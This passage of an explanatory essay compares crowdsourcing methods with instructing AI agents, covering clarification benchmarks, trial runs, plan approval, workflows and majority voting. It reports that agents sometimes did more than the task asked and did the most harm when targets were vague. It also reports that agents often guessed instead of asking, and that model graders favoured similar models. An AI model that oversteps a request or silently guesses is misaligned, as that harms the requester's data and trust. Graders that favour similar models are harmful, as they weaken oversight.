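| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An answer about the goal lost most of its value between 10% and 30% of the way through. The exact figures are uncertain because the samples were small (18 combinations of request and model for goals and 28 for data sources).

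Gulati and colleagues found that code repair agents succeeded on 71% of requests when they learned the goal 90% of the way through, compared with 46% when they never learned it. This contradicts their summary, where they write that an answer after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than no answer. Code is fairly easy to change, which may be why a late answer was still useful.

Agents left to themselves asked questions late. In 100 sessions per model on the simulated company's tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude Sonnet 4.5 halfway through. But Pu and colleagues had measured rates of 87%, 79% and 32% respectively for the same models on tasks from the same benchmark. How often a model asks evidently depends heavily on the set-up, as it did in AM-Bench.

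### Obstacles and gaps

An agent may also need to contact the user when it discovers something during the work. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 516 errands in simulated versions of apps such as Amazon and Spotify. Some requests fit several things, as when the user wants to return "the shirt I bought last week" but bought more than one. In other cases, the errand is impossible as stated, or the user wants to confirm something before the agent goes ahead. In one errand, a user's brother has sent money for some shopping, but the amount doesn't match the prices. When the agent points this out, the user finds that the brother forgot to mention a paper shredder.

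The best agent, using Claude Opus 4.7, asked all the necessary questions and finished the errand correctly 48.6% of the time. GPT-5.5 did so 41.8% of the time. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 all the answers in advance, it completed 78.1% of the errands, and when the user refused to answer anything, it completed 12.8%. So most of the difficulty was in getting and using the answers, though some was in the errands themselves.

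The errands with only one of these problems suggest that agents are more likely to ask when something prompts them to. Opus 4.7 succeeded on 61.8% of impossible requests and 60.8% of those that needed confirmation, but only 50.0% of those that could refer to several things. The other five models also did worst on these ambiguous requests when they worked by writing code, which generally gave the best results. An agent that tries something impossible is likely to get an error message, and a user who wants to confirm something has often said so, but an agent can return the wrong shirt without either prompt.

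Some agents asked for clarification but forgot part of the original request when the reply arrived, or sent several questions at once and mixed up the answers. ClarifyBench, which Suri and colleagues introduced in 2025, also includes ambiguous and impossible requests, but Pu and colleagues note that it covers shorter exchanges.

### Needless questions and unnoticed gaps

Agents can ask unnecessary questions and miss necessary ones, and the same agent often does both. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), agents used a computer on behalf of simulated users with different personalities, who left some of their requirements unsaid. On tasks that involved finding information, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a clarification question in more than 5% of runs. Of the 609 questions the models asked in total, 24% were about something the user had left out, 53% were about something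 the user had already stated, and the rest were unrelated to any requirement.

Making an agent ask more questions is not enough, because many of the extra questions may be about the wrong things, and they take up the user's time. *ClarEval* (2026), a test of programming agents, penalizes excessive or fragmented questions because they demand mental effort. Combining all the questions in one message can also cause problems, such as the mixed-up answers in AppWorld-UL. Compound questions were also the most common fault Pu and colleagues found in LHAW. A short numbered list might be a reasonable compromise, though none of these studies tested one.

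Sometimes the agent can find the answer without asking the user. *iPrefBench* (2026) tests phone agents with access to the user's history, and separates details that are in the history from those that only the user knows. By default, even the best agent asked for just 44.3% of the details known only to the user.

An agent can miss a gap in a request and still succeed, which makes the miss harder to detect. *EgoUseBench* (2026) gave agents first-person images along with ambiguous requests to select an item on a website. Four models made the right final selection in 78 of 112 runs. In 69 of those 78, at least two items still fitted the request when the agent chose, and the agent had received an answer that settled the question in only three. Most of the correct selections were therefore guesses, but a requester who saw only the results would think that the agents understood ambiguous requests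 well. Sooner or later, guessing would produce a wrong choice.

### What a simulated user hides

All these tests use a language model to play the user, since hiring people to answer thousands of questions would be slow and expensive. A simulated user can be reliable in a narrow role. Chen and colleagues gave theirs a list of questions and answers and told it to deflect any other question with replies such as "Please decide it yourself". They checked 312 of its replies and found four wrong. GPT-5.5's score stayed between 39.2% and 44.5% when they changed the model playing the user.

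But this user always knows the missing detail, replies at once and never gets tired of questions. WingIt's requesters had similar advantages. A real requester may take hours to reply or may answer a slightly different question. The tests therefore show roughly how much a good answer helps, but they leave out most of the delay, misunderstanding and annoyance that asking can cause.

A looser simulation creates the opposite problem. In *PersonaCUABench*, 78% of the simulated users' replies added details that were not in the task, and 9% contradicted it. In one case, an agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and all four runs failed. The agent succeeded when given the original request, on which it asked nothing. Runs with a contradictory reply averaged 0.14, compared with 0.29 for other runs. Real requesters also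 misremember things and make up answers, though nobody knows whether they do so about as often.

Simulated users may also make agents look worse than they are. A colleague who gets a confused question will often see what the agent has misunderstood and explain that too, but a simulated user that can only answer from a list won't.

### Training models to ask

Developers have started to train models to ask clarifying questions. Anthropic writes that it trains Claude to do this when a task is ambiguous, and encourages other developers to do the same. Research groups have published several methods. In *When and What to Ask* (2026), each practice request comes with a list of points that the model must settle before it gives a final answer. Another model checks whether those points were settled, and training rewards the responses that pass. *CLAIM* (2026) combines a measure of the model's uncertainty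 with a language model's judgement of whether the request is ambiguous, and finds that neither is enough alone.

*CLEAT* (2026) comes closest to the rule above because it trains agents to ask according to the predicted value of the answer. An agent that learns only to detect ambiguity will ask about every ambiguous detail, including those that make no difference. Tests also need some complete requests, because an agent that always asks will look excellent if every request is incomplete. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) removes information from only half of the tasks, so both needless and missed questions count as errors.

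A model trained with simulated users may learn to ask too many questions if training doesn't penalize them. A fixed penalty for each question would help, but the right penalty depends on whether the requester is at their desk or asleep, which the agent will have to find out from the request or the harness.

### How often deployed agents ask

Data from real use show that agents stop to ask for clarification, at least when someone is there. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to Cosmic, a software company that summarized the data, Claude asked in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, and people interrupted it in 7.1%.

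Anthropic also had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions by cause. When Claude stopped by itself, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%) and to get approval before an action (11%). When people interrupted, 32% did so to supply missing technical context or corrections. In some of these cases, Claude must have missed a gap that the user noticed in time.

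These figures don't measure whether Claude asked the right questions, and Anthropic warns that some may have been unnecessary or badly timed. They also come from interactive sessions, so they provide little evidence about what happens when the user is away.

### Getting an agent to ask

Requesters can help decide when an agent asks. On *PersonaCUABench* tasks that required an action, agents asked in 78% of runs, mostly for confirmation, when the user wanted to review the action first, and in 16% when the user told them to act. Huang and colleagues recommend listing the changes that need approval, and some of the professionals who wrote instructions for an AI similarly listed conditions for stopping. This works even if the agent would never have noticed a gap in its instructions, because the requester has already decided where it should stop.

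An agent that asks for approval before every irreversible action may not need to interrupt often. In Anthropic's data on software that companies built with its models, only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared to be irreversible. However, Claude made this estimate, and an agent can misjudge what is reversible, for example by assuming that a folder has a backup.

WingIt's practice of attaching a guess to every question should suit agents well. The requester can confirm "I plan to delete the 2025 folder, which nobody has opened for a year" with one word, and will probably spot a mistake in it faster than they could answer an open question. After asking, the agent can continue with any work it can undo. Waiting is also less of a problem for agents than it was for workers, who lose time in which they could earn money. When an agent asks a question, the drawbacks are mostly the delay and the demand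 on the requester's attention.

So it makes sense for the agent to ask its questions about the goal before the requester leaves. Answers were most useful then in Gulati and colleagues' tests, and the requester is most likely to be there to give them. For gaps that turn up later, the requester can say in advance which guesses are acceptable and which parts of the job should wait until morning.

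## Trial runs, feedback and revised instructions

A clarification request is only useful if the requester has an answer. Some requesters have never thought about the question, and others would change their answer after seeing a hundred more items. They may do better by running a small trial, looking at the results and rewriting the instructions.

### Requesters who change their minds

People's idea of a category often shifts while they sort items into it. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014), in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, call this concept evolution. Someone collecting web pages about travel might accept an airline's home page, then come across the airline's job adverts and wonder whether those count as travel.

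The shift can be large even among specialists. Amershi (2016), in *Better Machine Learning Through Data*, reports that nine machine learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, they gave 81.7% of the pages the same label both times and changed about 37. Some of these changes were presumably slips. But for six of the nine experts, the changes were significantly lopsided, as when many more pages go from "yes" to "no" than the reverse, and random slips wouldn't usually produce that pattern.

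This limits what any instructions can achieve. A worker who had learned one expert's idea perfectly in the first session would have seemed wrong about nearly a fifth of the pages if the expert had checked the work four weeks later.

Kulesza and colleagues' remedy, structured labelling, lets people sort items into named groups within "yes" and "no". Someone looking for pictures of cats can keep one group for lions and another for cat posters, and move a whole group if they change their mind. People revised more labels with this tool than with ordinary labelling, and their labels were more consistent. The groups are nearly a first draft of the instructions, since each one pairs a kind of boundary case with a decision.

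### Nineteen novices and one job

Even when requesters know what they want, they can turn it into very different tasks. Papoutsaki, Guo and colleagues (2015), in *Crowdsourcing from Scratch*, gave 19 students with no crowdsourcing experience $30 each to spend on Mechanical Turk. The class had to collect ten pieces of information, such as rank, research area and degrees, about every professor in 50 American computer science departments. Two students covered each department, which produced 99 usable datasets. The students came up with six designs:

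| Design | What one worker had to do | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Find everything about a whole department | 14 |
| Column by column | Find one kind of information for a whole department | 23 |
| Iterative | Add to or correct a spreadsheet shared with other workers | 14 |
| Classic micro | Find everything about one professor | 33 |
| Chunks | Find everything about a group of professors | 10 |
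| Nano | Find one fact about one professor | 5 |

Accuracy averaged about 72%. The classic micro design produced significantly more accurate data than the chunks or column-by-column designs, but the students also chose their own pay and wording, so the design may not explain the difference. Pay had almost no relation to accuracy.

Some errors came from details the students had not thought to specify. Many didn't say how to write university names, so workers entered "UIUC" and "University of Illinois" for the same place, and the scoring program counted some of these variants as mistakes. Most professors had never held a postdoctoral position, but workers on the nano tasks were reluctant to report that they had found nothing and tended to enter something unrelated. A trial run covering five professors would probably have exposed both problems.

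Papoutsaki and colleagues recommend test tasks, mainly to set pay, because requesters who know how to find the information underestimate how long a stranger will need. Only about half of the students created tasks to verify their data. Most of the others had planned to but dropped the idea when money ran short.

### A few workers before the launch

*Prototype Tasks* (Gaikwad, Chhibber and colleagues, 2017) describes a procedure that made such trials compulsory on Daemo, an experimental crowdsourcing marketplace. The requester picked a few items, and three to seven paid workers did the task on them and commented on its design. The requester read the comments and answers, revised the task and then launched it.

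To test the procedure, Gaikwad and colleagues had seven experienced requesters each design three tasks. The tasks were to classify ten websites by their stance on legalizing marijuana, copy the text that answered a search query, and summarize a video. The researchers gave the requesters a short description of each task and the results they should aim for. After the trial and the revision, new workers did either the original or the revised version. The requesters then compared pairs of results without knowing which version each came from, and preferred those from the revised tasks 51 times out of 82.

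This improvement is useful but not dramatic, since 41 out of 82 would mean no difference. The significance test treats the 82 comparisons as independent, although they come from 21 pairs of designs, so it overstates the evidence. This weakens Gaikwad and colleagues' argument that a significant result from only seven requesters indicates a large effect. The study also had no requesters revise their tasks without seeing comments. Rereading their own instructions alongside some bad answers might have produced part of the gain.

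Almost half of the comments (49%) were about the task page's interface and accessibility. The rest were about vague instructions, missing examples and bad grammar. Workers readily report a broken button, but the requester has to check the answers for misreadings that workers haven't noticed.

### Grouping the workers' confusion

A requester who tries a task on hundreds of items may get more comments than they can read. Bragg, Mausam and Weld (2018), in *Sprout*, built a tool that sorts the confusion first. It works like this:

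1. The requester writes a first version, such as "Is this an image of a car?", and workers label a sample.
2. The program picks out the items on which workers disagreed.
3. Other workers decide whether each of these items is ambiguous under the current instructions. If they think it is, they add a rule that would settle it, such as one about toy cars. If they think it isn't, they write a test question with the answer and an explanation.
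4. The program groups the items by the workers' rules and puts the largest groups at the top.
5. The requester goes through the groups, decides each one and edits the instructions. They can add items as examples and choose test questions.
6. The program turns the test questions into a tutorial and an entry test for new workers, and the cycle can start again.

The requester alone decides what counts, and Sprout discards workers' "yes" or "no" answers on ambiguous items. Sprout draws its unclear cases from the requester's own data, whereas workers in Find-Resolve-Label search the web for them.

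Bragg and colleagues found that workers gave feedback the requester could use unchanged when they had to edit the instructions rather than explain an ambiguity. The edits were short phrases such as "is a toy bird", whereas the explanations were long comments, including one about whether a bird made of Lego met the criteria.

Eleven students then acted as requesters, with 18 minutes for each of two tasks, one on recognizing images of cars and the other on recognizing websites about travel. Each student used Sprout for one task and structured labelling for the other, and most preferred Sprout. Two crowdsourcing experts, one of them an author of the study, rated the instructions from 1 to 5 by how many kinds of ambiguous item they covered. For the car task, they gave Sprout's instructions averages of 4.0 and 3.2, compared with 2.8 and 2.0 for structured labelling. For the travel task, the ratings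 did not differ at all.

Bragg and colleagues call the difference on the car task weakly significant, but with *p* = 0.11 it could well be due to chance. Sprout's instructions for the travel task were about 50% longer and had more examples, yet the experts rated them no higher. The researchers couldn't measure whether workers did better with Sprout's instructions, because each student had their own idea of what counted as a car and there was no answer key.

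One participant wanted to label some items herself before seeing what confused the workers, so that it wouldn't bias her idea of the task. This seems sensible, because a requester with no firm view about toy cars may adopt whatever rule a worker proposes. That is fine if the decision is arbitrary, but not if the labels will train a self-driving car.

### Deciding after the labelling

Requesters can also put off these decisions until the labelling is done. *Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) points out that complete guidelines are often too much work to write, even for simple concepts, and that screening out bad workers doesn't help when honest workers read the task differently.

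In Revolt, workers label the items without detailed guidelines. If they agree about an item, the label stands. If they disagree, they explain their choices, and workers then use the explanations to sort the disputed items into groups. The requester then gives each group a label. A requester who later decides that wolves should count as dogs can relabel the group of wolves without paying for new work.

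Revolt requires workers to explain and sort every disputed item, which Bragg and colleagues consider prohibitively expensive for large collections, whereas Sprout requires this work only for a sample. They also note that Chang and colleagues tested Revolt with simulated requesters. Both tools depend on disagreement between workers, so if every worker assumes that a wolf is not a dog, neither tool will bring wolves to the requester's attention.

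### Feedback while the work goes on

A trial run improves the instructions for later workers, and feedback can also improve the work of someone who has already started. Dow, Kulkarni and colleagues (2012), in *Shepherding the Crowd Yields Better Work*, tested this with 105 workers who each wrote reviews of six products they owned. The first group received no assessment. Workers in the second group assessed each of their own reviews against a checklist of features, such as whether it compared the product with others. For the third group, an expert filled in the same checklist and could add comments while the worker wrote the next review. Workers in the second and third groups could go back and edit their reviews.

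Self-assessment and expert feedback both led to better reviews than no assessment, and workers in both groups improved from one review to the next. Overall, expert feedback did no better than self-assessment, though Dow and colleagues had expected it to help more. It did lead workers to revise more. It also took a lot of the expert's time, about 60 hours, although that included assessing all three groups to avoid bias.

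All three groups had seen the checklist's main points and examples of good and bad reviews before they started. Self-assessment therefore gave workers little new information, and probably helped by making them apply criteria they had skimmed or forgotten. The checklist also described what makes any review good. If the requester had wanted something unusual, such as reviews that never mention price, workers couldn't have discovered it by assessing themselves, and expert feedback might have had a clearer advantage.

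Papoutsaki and colleagues also found that students who wrote to workers to recognize good work got significantly more accurate data than students who didn't. However, this was one of many comparisons, and the students chose whether to write.

### The labellers who trained language models

OpenAI ran into the same problem when it used people's judgements to train language models. In an early project on summaries, its labellers gave high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought were poor. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues therefore trained their labellers with detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. The labellers then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time about which of two summaries was better. The researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, so there was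 little room for improvement.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used a similar approach in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the work that led to ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. The researchers kept rewriting the instructions as they found confusing passages and worked out what they wanted to measure, which is an example of concept evolution in a team of specialists.

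Developers have since moved part of this work from labellers to written criteria and programs. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic wrote a list of principles and had a model use them to judge which answers were less harmful. DeepSeek trained its R1 model (2025) largely on problems whose answers a program could check. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to open-ended questions by giving each question a checklist and having a model grade answers against it. People still have to decide what goes into the principles and checklists, and they can revise them after seeing what a model does with them.

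### Trial runs with an agent

Trial runs are easier to arrange with an agent than with workers. The requester doesn't have to recruit anyone, and a second attempt takes little time and costs only the fee for using the model. An agent usually starts a new session with no memory of the last one, so a rerun is a fair test of whether the revised instructions are enough. A worker who tries the task again remembers the first attempt, so the requester needs new workers for the same test.

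A better result on the second run may be luck, since identical runs in AM-Bench sometimes had different outcomes even with complete instructions. If the job is short, it makes sense to run each version of the instructions a few times.

A trial is well worth running before a large batch. If an agent is to label 10,000 images, a trial of 50 is 0.5% of the full run, and at ten seconds an image the requester can check the labels in just over eight minutes. But a random sample of 50 can easily miss a boundary case. If 2% of the images show toy dogs, the sample has a 36% chance (0.98^50) of containing none. After three rounds of 50 new images each, that chance falls to 5%. Using new images in each round therefore tests the revised instructions and also turns up more boundary cases. A requester could instead follow Sprout's approach and look first at images on which different models disagree.

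But many jobs for agents have only one item. Bragg (2018), in *Self-Improving Crowdsourcing*, warns that designing a crowdsourcing task well takes so much effort that the requester may be better off doing a small job themselves. Requesters who post thousands of similar items can spread that effort over all of them, but someone who wants one report written or one disk tidied can't. They can treat a five-minute run as the trial, then fix the request and start again. But rerunning an overnight job takes another night, so they need to see something before the first run ends.

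Rerunning an agent is also easy only if the first run had no lasting effects. The requester can run the agent on a copy of the files, but can't recall an email the agent has sent to a customer.

### Approving a plan

The requester can see a plan early. Claude Code, for example, has a mode in which the agent reads files and proposes a plan but makes no changes until the user accepts it. Reading a plan takes a few minutes, and if the agent has misunderstood the goal, the mistake will often be obvious.

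Approval works only if the person can tell a good plan from a bad one. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use an agent for everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying credit card bills. The agent wrote a plan, then carried it out step by step, and the researchers varied whether people took part in each stage. The agent worked well when the plan was good and people were involved where necessary in carrying it out. But people also readily trusted plausible but wrong plans.

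A plan can also be too general to reveal the problem. In the disk-space example, the researcher would probably approve "remove files that are no longer needed", but she would object at once to "delete the folder measurements_2025, 60 gigabytes, last opened a year ago". She should ask for a dry run, in which the agent lists exactly what it would delete and deletes nothing. This can catch violations of limits she never thought to state, because she only has to recognize her own data in the list. Agents in UnderSpecBench did the most harm when the target was vague, and listing the targets makes them specific.

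Some parts of a job are hard to judge from a plan. A requester may approve the outline of a report and realize only when reading the draft that they wanted something shorter and less technical. In such cases, it is better to have the agent write one section, then stop and ask what the biggest problem is. In Salehi and colleagues' study, this question suited early drafts.

Gulati and colleagues' results on late answers suggest checking a run within its first 10%, which is the first 48 minutes of an eight-hour run. Their tasks were much shorter, so the fraction may not apply to longer runs, but a requester who wants to check a long overnight run should probably do so before going to bed.

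Suppose there is a 20% chance that the agent has misread the goal, and that a misreading wastes all the work so far. An eight-hour run without a check then wastes 1.6 hours on average. Checking after 48 minutes reduces that to about 10 minutes, plus the time the requester spends checking.

### Corrections during a run

Experienced users seem to rely a good deal on corrections. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, new users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, even though experienced users let it act without approval more often. They apparently moved from checking each action to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong.

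But later corrections may not fully make up for an incomplete first request. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues tested 15 language models and found that they performed 39% worse on average when they got the details of a task over several messages than when they got a complete request at the start. When the researchers put the same pieces together in one message, the models did about 95% as well as with the original request, so the rewording wasn't the main cause of the drop. The models tended to guess early, answer too soon and then stick to that answer.

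Laban and colleagues tested conversations rather than long runs with tools, and current models probably recover better. The models in their tests received details late, which is not quite the same as being told they had made a mistake. Still, agents in AppWorld-UL had a related problem when they forgot part of the original request after a reply.

Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to gather everything they have said into one request and start again. This is usually the better choice for an agent on a short job, and it leaves the requester with improved instructions. On a long job, restarting throws away good work along with the bad, so the requester could have the agent save its work at intervals and restart from the last sound version with the full, corrected request.

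A requester can ask an agent to start over as often as the budget allows. But a crowd worker who has spent an hour on a job will be reluctant to throw the work away, and may reasonably expect to be paid for both attempts.

### Corrections that last

Workers in Dow and colleagues' study improved over six reviews, and a worker who returns a month later may remember what the requester wanted. Correcting an agent, however, doesn't normally change the underlying model, so the correction lasts only as long as it stays in the agent's context. It reaches the next session only if someone, or the harness, writes it down.

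A stated preference can lose its effect even within one conversation. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025) had users state a preference and later ask a question that depended on it. After ten turns on other subjects, most of the models tested followed the preference less than 10% of the time without a reminder. A reminder just before the question helped considerably. The models were from 2024, so the figure is surely out of date, but repeating an important limit in a long session takes only a sentence.

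Corrections meant to last between sessions usually go in an instruction file such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. Some harnesses also let the agent keep its own notes. Experiments by Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that a written correction will have an effect, since agents followed even incidental instructions in these files. A requester can check whether a correction worked by starting a new session and retrying a task that went wrong before.

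The same obedience makes old corrections risky. The researcher may tell the agent never to touch her measurements, then publish them and, a year later, want them moved to an archive. An agent that reads the old rule will leave them where they are. An agent that writes notes for itself can also turn a single decision into a general rule, recording "keep this folder" as "never delete folders".

A requester whose ideas change as much as those of Amershi's nine experts should therefore reread the file occasionally and delete what no longer applies. Recording the reason with each correction, for example "keep the 2025 measurements until the paper is out", helps both the requester and the agent tell when the rule has expired.

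## Dividing, repeating and checking the work

Even with clear instructions, some crowd workers did careless work, and requesters usually couldn't tell in advance which ones would. So requesters split jobs into steps, gave the same step to several workers and had other workers check the results. People now organize AI agents in similar ways. This can remove many individual mistakes, but not a misunderstanding that everyone shares, including the checkers.

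### Find-Fix-Verify

Bernstein, Little and colleagues (2010) built *Soylent*, a Microsoft Word add-in that sent a writer's text to Mechanical Turk workers to shorten or proofread. They found that roughly 30% of the work on open-ended tasks like these was poor, and blamed much of it on two types of worker.

The "Lazy Turker" does as little as possible to get paid. When Bernstein and colleagues asked for corrections to a paragraph full of errors, one worker fixed a single misspelled word. The "Eager Beaver" does more than the requester wanted. Another worker, asked to reword a phrase, replaced the writer's one adjective with ten in a row. AI agents in UnderSpecBench also often did more than the task needed, even when the request named the target exactly.

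Bernstein and colleagues designed a procedure called Find-Fix-Verify to contain both types. To shorten a paragraph, it works like this:

1. Find: Ten workers each mark at least one passage that could be shorter. The program keeps the passages that at least 20% of them marked.
2. Fix: Five workers see each of these passages highlighted in its paragraph and rewrite it. They can't edit anything else.
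3. Verify: Five workers who didn't do any of the rewriting flag versions that have bad style or change the meaning. A majority vote removes the bad versions.

The Fix step assigns the passage to be fixed because a lazy worker, given the choice, would pick the easiest problem. Assigning the passage also stops an eager worker from rewriting the whole page.

The procedure cut five texts to between 78% and 90% of their original length, at an average of $1.41 per paragraph. The median shortening took about two minutes of work and 18.5 minutes of waiting for workers to accept the tasks. Bernstein and colleagues didn't test whether one careful worker could have done as well for the same $1.41.

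The checking was only moderately effective. Of 126 suggested rewrites, 37 were ungrammatical. The Verify step removed 19 of these but also 15 good ones, so the share of ungrammatical rewrites fell only from 29% to 20%. Checking worked better in proofreading, where workers voted for the best correction instead of flagging bad ones. Workers found 33 of the 49 errors, and the winning corrections fixed 29 of those 33, even though 45% of the suggested corrections were ungrammatical. Choosing the best version is probably easier than flagging the bad ones, because only one suggestion has to be good and voters have to pick it.

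Workers who knew nothing about an author could check the grammar but not whether the text suited the author's taste. For example, they removed the triple dashes that one author liked to use.

Splitting the work also caused mistakes. One sentence contained two parallel phrases, each with an explanation in brackets. One worker shortened a phrase by cutting its explanation, while another cut the other phrase and kept its explanation. Kittur (2015), commenting on a later version of the paper, notes that the procedure has trouble with changes that affect a large area or several related places. In that version, Bernstein and colleagues add that small steps may frustrate skilled workers because they can't make large changes.

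Soylent also let people write their own requests, a small test of how well they conveyed their intent. Ten students and office staff each saw an example of a job's input and output and described the job in their own words. One of the researchers wrote five more requests. On average, 88% of the workers understood the request, though only 71% of the results were flawless. Misunderstandings typically came from requests with two requirements, such as finding a picture and showing that its licence allowed reuse. Workers read far enough to learn that they needed a picture, found one and stopped. A separate step for checking the licence would probably have caught this.

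### Who divides the goal

Shortening a paragraph involves the same steps every time, so Bernstein and colleagues could design them once. For a larger job, somebody has to decide what the parts are. In CrowdForge, a system from 2011, the requester designed a sequence using three kinds of step. To produce an encyclopedia article, for example, some workers wrote an outline, others collected facts for each heading, and others turned the facts into paragraphs.

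Turkomatic (2012) also gave this task to workers, who could either do a job or split it into smaller jobs for others to do or split again. According to 1Cademy's *Crowdsourcing Workflows*, a page of notes on the system, jobs succeeded when requesters used editing tools to guide the work. Without that guidance, workers had to plan with only a limited understanding of what the requester wanted. Splitting a job well requires knowing its purpose, so it is risky to leave the splitting to someone who has seen only a short description.

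### When the plan turns out to be wrong

In *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (2017), Retelny, Bernstein and Valentine object to fixed steps, even those the requester designed. They studied 22 workers in six teams that followed set workflows to build websites. The workflows helped the teams coordinate but often stopped workers from changing the plan when it no longer suited the job.

According to 1Cademy's *Workflows Prevent Workers from Pivoting* (2021), workers sometimes saw a better option but couldn't act on it. They also tended to think about their own part rather than the finished product, because they could complete each step alone. Members of teams organized by role could talk to each other and change course together. Suppose a programmer assigned to build a booking form discovers that the client's calendar can't accept online bookings. Under a strict workflow, she is still expected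 to build the form.

These were case studies, so they don't show how much better the same teams would have done without a workflow. They are also consistent with Soylent's results, because shortening a paragraph rarely reveals anything that would change the plan. Fixed steps make sense for a job that someone has done many times. When the requirements emerge during the work, whoever discovers them has to be able to change the plan or reach someone who can.

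Dividing work among AI agents seems to involve a similar trade-off. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues compared single agents with several kinds of team. On financial analysis, which splits easily into parallel parts, teams with a central coordinator did 80.9% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. A single agent can revise its plan whenever it learns something, so dividing a job makes sense only if its parts are fairly independent.

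### Crowdsourcing procedures with models as the workers

Researchers began replacing the workers in these procedures with language models in 2023. In *LLMs as Workers in Human-Computational Algorithms?* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), students rebuilt several crowdsourcing procedures with models as the workers. The models could do some of the workers' jobs, but success varied with the skills each step needed and with how well the student understood what models could do.

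Grunde-McLaughlin, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows*, rebuilt three procedures with GPT-3.5 Turbo and compared each with a single prompt. Their versions were far slower and made many more calls to the model:

| Job | Calls to the model | Time | Time with a single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting a list into categories | 18,898 | 44 minutes | 24 seconds |
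| Shortening a text | 127 | 105 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Writing a short story | 2,398 | 24 minutes | 22 seconds |

The extra work helped most clearly with sorting. With a single prompt, 84% of the results left out at least one item from the list, and the model also invented items. The longer procedure didn't omit or invent any items. It also produced more detailed categories, and made sorting mistakes at about the same rate.

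The results for the other two jobs were mixed. The shortening procedure was good at trimming a long text to a chosen length, but it left some abrupt transitions and did poorly on drastic cuts. For stories, 200 crowd workers voted 137 to 63 for the longer procedure on originality, but slightly preferred the single prompt on plot and coherence. The overall vote was 112 to 88, a gap that could easily be chance.

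Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had to change all three procedures to make them work with a model. One change was to make the steps smaller. Crowd workers had suggested categories for eight items at a time, but the model tended to lump the items together, so they gave it one at a time. In the shortening task, they split the Fix step into editing, merging and deleting steps.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also added checks for mistakes that crowd workers hadn't made. The model "shortened" phrases that weren't in the text, wrote replacements that were longer than the original and altered quotations. Crowd workers usually know not to change quotations, so the original instructions hadn't needed to include that rule. The researchers wrote ordinary programs to catch these mistakes, which was more reliable than having a model look for them.

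Finally, getting varied suggestions from the model took work. Crowd workers naturally have different ideas, but the model kept making generic suggestions for the stories, such as adding more detail. Asking it to avoid its earlier suggestions seemed to make it repeat them more. It worked better to generate many suggestions and have the model check each one separately for repetition and other faults, which removed nearly half of them.

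Many of these changes made up for the weaknesses of an old model that could read only a short text at once. Current agents need much less of this help. Even in 2023, a single prompt that told the model to find, fix and verify in turn came closer to the full shortening procedure than a plain prompt did, and it used one call where the full procedure used 127. The programmed checks are more likely to remain useful, because a program that compares quotations with the original doesn't depend on how good the model is.

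### What a majority vote can correct

Requesters also repeat work to make it more reliable. Suppose five workers answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a probability *p* of being right. The majority is right if at least three of them are, which has a probability of

*p*⁵ + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + 10*p*³(1 − *p*)²

The three terms are the probabilities of getting five, four and three correct answers. If each worker is right 70% of the time, the sum is 0.168 + 0.360 + 0.309, or about 84%.

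Voting makes things worse when most people are wrong in the same way. In the tests of WingIt, workers who had no way to ask about unclear instructions gave the intended answer 39% of the time. If the other 61% all shared one wrong reading, a vote of five would be right only 30% of the time. WingIt's workers who asked and got a reply were right about 63% of the time. The table shows what voting would do in each case:

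| One worker is right | Vote of 5 | Vote of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84% | 98% |
| 63% | 73% | 91% |
| 39% | 30% | 13% |

The bottom row is a worst case because it assumes that all the wrong answers match, and WingIt's workers didn't all make the same mistake. If the wrong answers were scattered, the intended one could be the most common with only 39% of the votes. Still, a requester should clarify the instructions before paying more workers to repeat the task, because going from one worker to 25 could otherwise make the result much less accurate.

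Even the 70% row depends on the workers making different mistakes. If every worker gets the same 70 of 100 items right, a vote is right on only those 70, however many workers take part.

### Mistakes that models share

Different AI models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies.

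Some of this agreement would happen anyway. On a question with four options, two models that each picked a wrong answer at random would agree a third of the time. If the answer key has a mistake, good models will also agree on a correct answer that is marked wrong. But *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) adjusted for chance agreement and also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models improved. When models graded other models' answers, the graders favoured models similar to themselves.

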